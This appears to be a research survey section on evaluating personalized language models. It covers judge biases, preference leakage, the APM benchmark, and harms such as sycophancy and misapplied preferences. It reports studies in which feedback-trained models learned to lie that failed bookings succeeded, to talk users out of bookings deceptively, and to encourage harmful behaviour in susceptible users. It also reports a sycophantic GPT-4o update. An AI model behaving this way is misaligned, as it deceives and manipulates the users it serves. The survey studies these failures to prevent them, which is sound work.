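Spohn and colleagues, whose benchmark APM tests style personalization, checked whether a judge can tell a personalized response from one that merely sounds personal. Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 prompts under three conditions: with no added instruction, when told to write as if it knew the user well, and when told to be warm. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B also answered the prompts. Neither model had any information about a user. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated general quality and then rated personalization under three conditions: with no profile, with a random list of user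 attributes, and with a written persona.

| Writer | Quality | Personalization, no profile | Personalization, random attributes | Personalization, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.8B, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| 27B, "knows the user" | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| 27B, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

The stated scale runs from 1 to 10, so averages of 0.81 and 0.68 should be impossible. The judge may have given zeros, or the program may have recorded failed ratings as zeros. The comparisons within that column are therefore less certain than the others.

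The jump from 1.90 to 8.89 is partly due to asking the judge to rate personalization without a user profile, when it could rate only how personal a response sounded. The smaller increases in the last two columns are more worrying, because there the judge had a description to check the response against. Pretending to know the user raised both scores even though it lowered general quality, so controlling for quality would not remove this bias. General quality also affects the personalization ratings, since the larger model beat the smaller one on all three.

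Mentioning a fact about the user can have a similar effect. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compared ratings of responses that explicitly mentioned a user's attributes with ratings of those that did not. Human ratings of the two differed by only 0.03 on a five-point scale. Several open-weight judges preferred the explicit mentions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 lower. Across five models, those that mentioned attributes more often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions more as judges (a rank correlation of 0.90). A judge may therefore prefer a policy that personalizes the way the judge does.

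### The judge's own family

Family bias is hard to measure because a family's answers may deserve to win. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges from four families compared answers from the same four families, and no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other three gave them 42.1%. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from their own judge, although the Qwen and Yi judges' scores alone would suggest that only the Qwen judge was biased.

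With this correction, all four families benefited, by 3.4 points for Llama up to 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human verdicts as a measure of quality did not shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain part of it. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity is the cause, because familiar text could also be better in ways the researchers did not measure.

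*Play Favorites* (2025) found a family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models tested favored their own image captions. Awuni and colleagues found an average gain of 6.7 points, which would be enough to make a personalized policy look successful against a baseline from another family.

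### Stereotypes about personas

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) warns that a demographic profile in a judge's prompt may activate stereotypes, which could move its verdicts away from the group's real judgements. A policy can make stereotyped assumptions about a user even without a profile. *Reading Between the Prompts* trained a classifier to read a user's ethnicity from a model's internal activations. For Gemma, the classifier labelled the user Asian in 98.8% of conversations that contained stereotypes about Asian people, but in only 7.4% of conversations without stereotypes. None of the users had stated their ethnicity.

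If the policy assumes the user belongs to a group and writes for a stereotype of that group, and the judge relies on the same stereotype, the score is circular because it only measures how well the response fits the stereotype. PERSONA's preference data has the same circularity.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a policy trained on data from a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and distinguished three ways the judge and the data-generating model can be related. They can be the same model, one can derive from the other (through further training or training on its output), or both can belong to the same model family.

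To measure the effect, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. For each student in a pair, the leakage score is

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

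and the two results are then averaged. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. The score measures how far two judges diverge, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

These are the scores for students based on Mistral 7B, with training data from GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
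|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage is not inevitable, and was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. It also depended on how the student learned. Imitating the teacher's answers produced the 23.6% leakage, while direct preference optimization on pairs labelled by the teacher produced 5.2%, and putting the teacher's answers in the prompt produced −2.7%. Personalization methods that use a model only to label preferences, as *Personalized Soups* did with GPT-4, may therefore be less prone to leakage than those that imitate the model's text.

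The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up habits of style and format. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on subjective tasks such as writing, which is a problem for personalization because most of its questions are subjective.

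### Hidden random preferences

In APM, Spohn and colleagues arrange the test so that a bias in the judge helps as often as it hurts, rather than trying to make the judge fair.

1. Each simulated user has one or two active attributes, out of ten that describe how people write. A value of +1 means that the user is, say, enthusiastic, and −1 means the opposite.
2. The model gpt-oss-120b rewrites ordinary prompts in that style, which gives the user a short conversation history.
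3. A random mapping turns attributes into preferences about ten qualities of responses, which the researchers call principles. In one run, enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers; in the next, they might dislike casual ones.
4. The personalized system reads the history and answers a new prompt. It knows the ten principles but not the attributes or the mapping. During training, it can ask for the simulated user's score for any response.
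5. The judge, again gpt-oss-120b, rates the response from 1 to 10 on each principle.

With a_u for the list of a user's attributes and C for the mapping, the user's preferences are p_u = C · a_u. The reward for a response y is

r = Σⱼ p_{u,j} · Jⱼ(y)

where Jⱼ(y) is the judge's rating on principle j. By default, C links each attribute to exactly one principle, with a random sign. A system that assumes enthusiastic people like enthusiastic answers gains nothing on average, so it has to learn the links from the training users' scores.

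### Why an unpersonalized system scores zero

Suppose a judge gives every response 9 out of 10 for elaborateness, and half the users like elaborate answers while the other half want the opposite. We can reverse the rating for the second half by subtracting it from 11. The rating then contributes 9 for the first half and 2 for the second, which averages 5.5. A rating of 3 would contribute 3 and 8, which also averages 5.5. In APM's reward, the sign of the preference reverses the rating instead, so a rating of 9 contributes 9 or −9 and averages zero.

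Spohn and colleagues applied the reversed scale to the four sets of answers in their demonstration, choosing at random which ratings to reverse. The averages were between 5.40 and 5.52. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the judge, because the reversals were unrelated to any user and even a perfectly personalized answer would have averaged 5.5.

The theorem behind APM concerns a system that does not use the conversation history. It makes two assumptions:

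- Every entry of C has a mean of zero.
- C is independent of the user's attributes, the prompt and the response.

The expected reward is then zero for any judge. To prove this, write the reward as a sum over principles j and attributes i:

E[r] = Σ E[C_ji · a_i · Jⱼ(y)] = Σ E[C_ji] · E[a_i · Jⱼ(y)] = 0

Independence allows the split into two factors. The first is always zero and the judge's bias appears only in the second, so the product is zero however large the bias is.

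A zero average reward does not guarantee a 50% win rate. For example, if a preference is +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, its mean is zero, but a response that always gets the higher rating wins only 25% of comparisons. For a 50% win rate, C must be independent of both responses, and C · a_u must be distributed symmetrically around zero for every possible a_u. The difference in reward between two responses is (C · a_u) · d, where d is the difference between their ratings. Under these conditions, the difference in reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, so each response wins half the time if ties count as half a win.

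### Results on APM

Spohn and colleagues ran the benchmark with ten random mappings, 4,000 training users and 1,000 test users. They compared several methods:

- Retrieval finds the three training users most similar to the new one and puts examples or a summary of their preferences in the prompt.
- Prompt optimization turns the history into a learned vector that steers the policy.
- Routing trains a classifier to predict from the history which principle matters most to the user, and in which direction, then tells the policy to write that way.
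- The oracle gives the policy the same kind of instruction, based on the user's true preference.

The table shows how many users' scores rose for each one whose score fell, relative to an unpersonalized answer:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Another unpersonalized answer | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Retrieval with examples | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval with summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
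| Prompt optimization | 1.00 | |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Oracle | 1.64 | 2.88 |

For Qwen, routing won 1.79 comparisons for every one it lost, or 64% of those that were not ties, compared with 54% for retrieval and 74% for the oracle. The oracle is given the user's preference but still loses about a quarter of these comparisons, partly because some questions leave little room for style.

Longer histories helped both methods. Routing rose from 1.52 wins per loss with one earlier prompt to 1.79 with two and 2.21 with four, while retrieval with summaries rose from 1.03 to 1.16 and 1.23. Routing also improved from 1.23 to 1.79 as the number of training users rose from 500 to 4,000. It reached 4.61 with only two attributes and two principles, because the task is easier when there are fewer possible preferences.

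### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only systems that are blind to the user. Once a system learns the mapping, its responses depend on C and the judge's errors no longer cancel. If the judge rates answers as more persuasive when they contain exclamation marks, a system can score well for users who want persuasive answers by adding exclamation marks.

The system must also have no information about the mapping, but training can give it some even if it never reads a history. For example, if most users in one run happened to want persuasive answers, training could teach the system to be persuasive to everyone. APM's comparison doesn't include a control trained on the same scores without histories. Routing improves with longer histories, which shows that it uses them, but such a control would show how much of its lead comes from them.

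The same model, gpt-oss-120b, writes the histories, supplies the training scores and judges the results. The random mapping prevents it from passing on associations between kinds of people and the styles they like, but a system can still learn what gpt-oss-120b scores as "casual" or "gentle", which may differ from what readers would describe that way. The histories may also reveal users' traits too easily. The phrase "tech savvy" was 190 times as common in the prompts of tech-savvy users as in other users' prompts, and real people rarely label themselves so explicitly.

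Random preferences remove stereotypes, but they also remove any real links between people and their tastes. Someone who writes short messages may well prefer short answers, but APM makes the opposite equally likely, so a system that has learned this kind of real pattern doesn't score higher for it. A high score shows that a system can learn arbitrary preferences from feedback and recognize them in a history. The same system could do better or worse at guessing a real person's taste.

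### An audit for judge bias

The following checks look for biases that favor a personalized system. They don't replace a comparison with users' own choices.

1. Swap positions. Judge every pair in both orders, report how often the verdict reverses, and count reversed pairs as ties. This removes the advantage of position but also discards any real preference on those pairs. If more than half the verdicts reverse, the judge is following the order and needs replacing. If it scores responses separately, vary the order of the criteria instead.

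2. Run unpersonalized controls. Two systems that know nothing about the user should each win about half their comparisons. One control should be told to write as if it knew the user, because a win for it over a plain answer exposes a judge that rewards tone. Another should have the same training as the personalized system but no user information, which separates personalization from better writing.

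3. Give the judge the wrong user's profile and leave the responses unchanged. Suppose the personalized response wins 70% of comparisons with the right profile and 62% with the wrong one. Only 8 of the 20 points above chance then clearly depend on the user. Because profiles often overlap, it is best to pick a user with opposite wishes.

4. Score narrow dimensions. "How elaborate is this response?" leaves less room for general quality than "How well does this suit the user?" On Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues found that a judge with a detailed rubric preferred the same response as human raters in 97.5% of pairs. That dataset's deliberately contrasting pairs made agreement easy. Narrow ratings also need balancing. In Spohn and colleagues' sample of 10,000 ordinary responses, the average rating was 7.26 for gentleness but only 2.22 for acknowledging uncertainty.

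5. Check that opposite ratings mirror each other. Ask the judge how far a response is elaborate, and separately how far it avoids being elaborate. On a 10-point scale the two ratings should add up to about 11, and across many responses their correlation should be close to −1. A judge that answers 9 and 7 likes the response on both questions, so subtracting its rating from 11 would misrepresent users with the opposite taste. Spohn and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b partly because it did well on this check.

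6. Repeat the test with a judge from another family, unrelated to the models that wrote the responses or the training data. Keep the responses fixed, as Awuni and colleagues did, and see whether the winner changes. Asking the same judge more often is a poor substitute, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five. Mixed panels also gained less than they would have if their members' errors were independent.

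When every available judge is related to the system, calibration can help. Li and colleagues found that, measured against human verdicts, GPT-4 wrongly favored models trained on its output more often than it wrongly favored their rivals, by 17.8 points. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points, while changing the prompt or paraphrasing the responses did not reduce it.

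## Checking what personalization damages

Even an unbiased judge measures only how well a response suits the user. Suppose someone who likes short answers asks how much of a painkiller they can safely take in a day. They may prefer an answer that gives the limit but omits the warning about liver disease. A reward model that scores this answer higher has predicted their preference correctly, but the answer could harm them.

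Earlier results suggest that personalization can cause such losses. In *PrefDisco*, accuracy fell when models adapted their answers to users, and Dong and colleagues' reward models became worse at judging safety after training on preference data. In APM, even the best of the methods that had to infer users' tastes lowered some users' scores. Evaluations therefore need other tests in addition to a preference score.

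### Correct answers that become wrong

*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether stating a preference makes models get facts wrong. It pairs each of 7,208 multiple-choice questions from three standard tests with a preference that should affect only the presentation, such as a wish for concise answers. Each model answers the questions with and without the preference. The breakage rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when the preference is added.

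GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest breakage rates, at about 5%, compared with 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral 7B. Breakage rates differ from losses in accuracy because a preference can also turn wrong answers into right ones. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a preference then breaks 40 of those answers and corrects 40 wrong ones, the breakage rate is 5% but accuracy is unchanged.

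Some of the breakage may have little to do with personalization. Adding a relevant preference to the prompt made 5.6% of Llama 3.3 70B's correct answers wrong, and adding five irrelevant ones, on topics such as vegan skincare and team-building retreats, made 5.5% wrong. Almost any addition to the prompt might change that many answers. Developers who repeat this test should add a control with neutral text of the same length.

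Asking models to reason step by step, showing them good examples, or having them criticize their own answers did not reliably help. Okite and colleagues therefore separated answering from personalizing in a method called Pref-Aligner:

1. The model answers the question without seeing the preference.
2. A second call to the same model receives the question, the answer and the preference. It edits the answer to fit the preference without answering the question again, or returns it unchanged if the preference is irrelevant.

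This cut Llama 3.3 70B's breakage rate from 5.6% to 1.1%, but the share of answers that were wrong or failed to follow the preference fell only from 9.0% to 6.5%. By subtraction, answers that were correct but didn't follow the preference rose from 3.4% to 5.4% of all answers, so the method gives up some personalization for accuracy. It also suits only preferences about presentation. For example, a vegetarian who asks for a dinner recipe and gets a beef stew needs a different recipe, which light editing won't provide.

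### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Information about a user could make it worse by revealing what that user wants to hear. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguish affective alignment from epistemic independence. Affective alignment means accommodating the user in tone, such as by validating their feelings. Epistemic independence means the model keeps its view when the user disagrees and questions the user's assumptions.

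They generated 500 personas by randomly combining demographics, personality traits and levels of intelligence. Nine models then responded to the same prompts with and without a persona, in three main settings. In the first two, the models gave advice on 250 personal questions and on 250 disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault. In the third, the model defended a position in a debate and the user said they strongly agreed or disagreed.

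GPT-4o-mini compared the two responses in each pair. The table shows how often it picked the personalized one, averaged over the nine models, so 50% means no effect:

| Which response... | Personal advice | Moral disputes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| validates the user's feelings more? | 65.8% | 63.8% | |
| hedges more? | 70.0% | 68.3% | |
| accepts the user's framing more? | 26.8% | 50.9% | |
| holds the user more responsible? | | 50.3% | |
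| is more open to the user's position? | | | 70.4% |

With personalization, the models gave warmer and more tentative advice, but they challenged the framing of personal questions more often and blamed users in moral disputes about as much as before. In debate, they became more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalization makes a model more independent as an adviser but less so as a peer.

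The contrast between roles is less certain than it looks, because the judge answered different questions in each. Its instructions for the debates defined openness largely as hedging, asking questions and sounding less confident. Hedging also increased in the advice settings, but there the researchers counted it as a change of tone. The debate result may therefore be the same change, labelled as openness. Asking the judge the same questions in every setting would show whether it is.

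Another weakness is that the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It compared responses in pairs and could not declare a tie. The researchers randomized the order of the responses and kept their lengths similar, which guards against known biases toward position and length, but a different judge might disagree about which responses are polite and which give way.

The controls are more convincing. In debates with one of the models, a sentence or two of demographics had a significant effect on openness, but a neutral passage about Washington, DC, did not. Personas made little difference on factual questions. When a user claimed to believe a wrong answer to a law or philosophy question, average accuracy fell by 14 to 15 points without a persona and 15 to 16 with one.

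Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates in which Qwen3 235B played both sides. Giving the defender its opponent's persona did not significantly change how often it switched sides. It switched more often when the opponent also argued from invented personal experience. But the invented experience changed the arguments, and the defender's instructions allowed it to reconsider if the arguments were compelling, so some of these switches may have been reasonable.

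A simple check for a deployed system is to ask it the same factual question on behalf of users with opposite views. The answers may differ in tone and examples but should state the same facts.

### Training on users' approval

A personalized reward model learns from what users approve of, and some users approve of responses that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

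In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made some users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage the behavior, while giving other users appropriate advice.

Information about users makes this targeting possible. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement earns a reward of +1 from them and −1 from anyone else. A policy that can't tell users apart averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 if it encourages everyone, so it learns not to. A policy that can identify the 2% can encourage only them, earning the +1 and avoiding the −1 from everyone else. Williams and colleagues expect models trained separately for each user to make the problem worse, though they did not test any.

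Average results can easily miss harm to a small group of users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Testers should therefore oversample users whose profiles suggest dependence or poor judgement, and report harmful responses to them separately.

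The remedies worked only partly. Harmful behavior persisted in the drug-use setting even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a judge model to remove harmful conversations from training often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about bookings to deceptively talking users out of making them.

The researchers used only simulated users and instructed them to reward bad responses. The experiment shows that training can produce targeting if such users exist, but not how common they are.

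User approval can mislead a developer even when a model isn't tailored to individuals. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of users made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

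The update had passed the tests a personalized system would normally face. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and released the update. Afterwards, OpenAI added one and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

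### Using a preference where it does not apply

A system can also do harm by applying a true preference to the wrong request, as when a taste for strong rhythms shapes a bedtime playlist. In the benchmark containing that example, Feng and colleagues label each stored preference according to how it should affect the answer. The assistant should ignore it, let it support a more general answer, or let it dominate. They then score five kinds of error:

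- **Filter bubble:** the answer covers only what fits the preference, although general suggestions would be appropriate.
- **Redundant information:** the answer mixes general and personalized suggestions when the user needs only one kind.
- **Under-personalization:** the answer ignores a relevant preference.
- **Low feasibility:** the answer includes impractical suggestions.
- **Verbose generation:** the answer repeats itself, for instance by restating the user's preferences.

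People correctly identified 86% of the preferences that an assistant should ignore. DeepSeek-V3 identified 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though their prompt included an instruction to consider whether each preference applied. When there were several preferences at once, people classified all of them correctly 73% of the time, and the models did so 2% to 6% of the time. The models rarely failed to use a preference that did apply, so a test that only checks whether an assistant uses what it knows would miss most of these errors.

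Feng and colleagues describe an inverse scaling effect, in which more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The three larger of the four models fit this pattern, but the smallest did worst, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

The proposed explanation is attraction bias, a tendency of language models to reuse words and styles already in the context. When a user asked for a present for a cat, stored preferences containing words like "reunion" and "lively" made those words more likely in the answer and pushed it towards a party theme. This fits the errors, but the same words would also become more likely if the model had misjudged which preferences were relevant. If attraction bias is the cause, the safest remedy is to keep irrelevant preferences out of the prompt.

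The researchers' own remedy, RP-Reasoner, compares several possible meanings of a request. It ranks them by how likely a user with these preferences would be to want each one, and by how likely that user would be to word the request that way if they meant it. Someone who wanted energetic music at bedtime would probably have said so, which counts against that reading. The system picks the meaning with the best combined rank.

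On failures collected from a commercial assistant, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt and only 13% for a prompt with a reminder to check relevance. Adding a warning like this to a prompt seems to need testing before anyone relies on it.

### Which preferences to refuse

Other preferences are harmful even when the system understands them perfectly. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that deciding which of them to serve is a choice about values that better prediction can't settle. They propose three levels of control, and no level may override the ones above it:

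| Level | Who sets the limits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Governments | No child abuse material or incitement to genocide |
| Organization | The company that provides the model or builds an application with it | Whether a model may adopt far-left or far-right views |
| User | The individual | Tone, length, reading level, what the system remembers |

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, adds that companies can set requirements as well as restrictions. A company might let users choose a sarcastic assistant but still require it to present several views on whether to legalize cannabis.

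In a reward model, such limits should work as a filter rather than as another term in the sum. Suppose a forbidden response carries a penalty of 5, but one user's reward for it is 6 higher than for the best permitted response. After the penalty, the forbidden response still scores 1 higher. If the system instead removes forbidden responses before ranking the rest, they can't be chosen, however strongly the user prefers them.

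Under the framework, the organization must decide the hardest cases. Few laws prohibit encouraging a lonely user to depend on a chatbot, and the user may welcome the encouragement. Kirk and colleagues note that people would not necessarily endorse, on reflection, the preferences a system learns from their behavior. But a company that overrides those preferences decides what is good for its users, and one that profits from their attention has an incentive to decide against their interests. The framework specifies who has this power but not how users could challenge its use.

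Gârbacea argues against relying on a single default. Every method of combining people's preferences favors some values over others, so declining to personalize is not neutral. Models asked what a wedding looks like, for example, tend to describe a Western one. A default also affects how much medical vocabulary a patient has to cope with. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI similarly conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users, and promised them more control.

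Gârbacea also claims that personalization helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. That would hold if systems always inferred preferences correctly and satisfying a preference never hurt the user. The broken answers, misapplied memories and targeted users described above are exceptions to her claim. But she accepts universal safety limits, so she disagrees with advocates of caution mostly about how much the middle level should forbid. The case for personalization is strongest for language, reading level and style, where a poor default causes real problems and serving the user's taste rarely harms anyone.

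### Privacy of user profiles

Every method of personalization needs information about the user, and systems infer much of it. Kirk and colleagues warn that this inference can amount to profiling people without their consent, especially when a system learns from behavior rather than from stated wishes. *Personalisation within bounds* cites a system that took the sentence "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence. It also cites evidence that people are more willing to disclose personal information to a personalized assistant, which would make profiles more sensitive over time. These arguments are based on related technologies rather than on measurements of personalized reward models.

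It is easy to delete a user's written description or user vector, but much harder to remove the person's influence from a shared model, because their choices also helped train components that serve everyone else. *Personalisation within bounds* points out that it is unclear how people could enforce their rights to erasure and transparency under European data protection law against such a model.

A user's profile can reveal sensitive traits even when the survey leaves out questions about them. A classifier could predict a user's apparent ethnicity from a language model's internal activations, so user vectors might reveal similar traits. Developers can check by asking volunteers to disclose their religion or health, training a classifier to predict this information from some volunteers' vectors, and testing it on the others. If the classifier does better than guessing, the vectors contain sensitive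 information and need the same protection as direct answers to sensitive questions.
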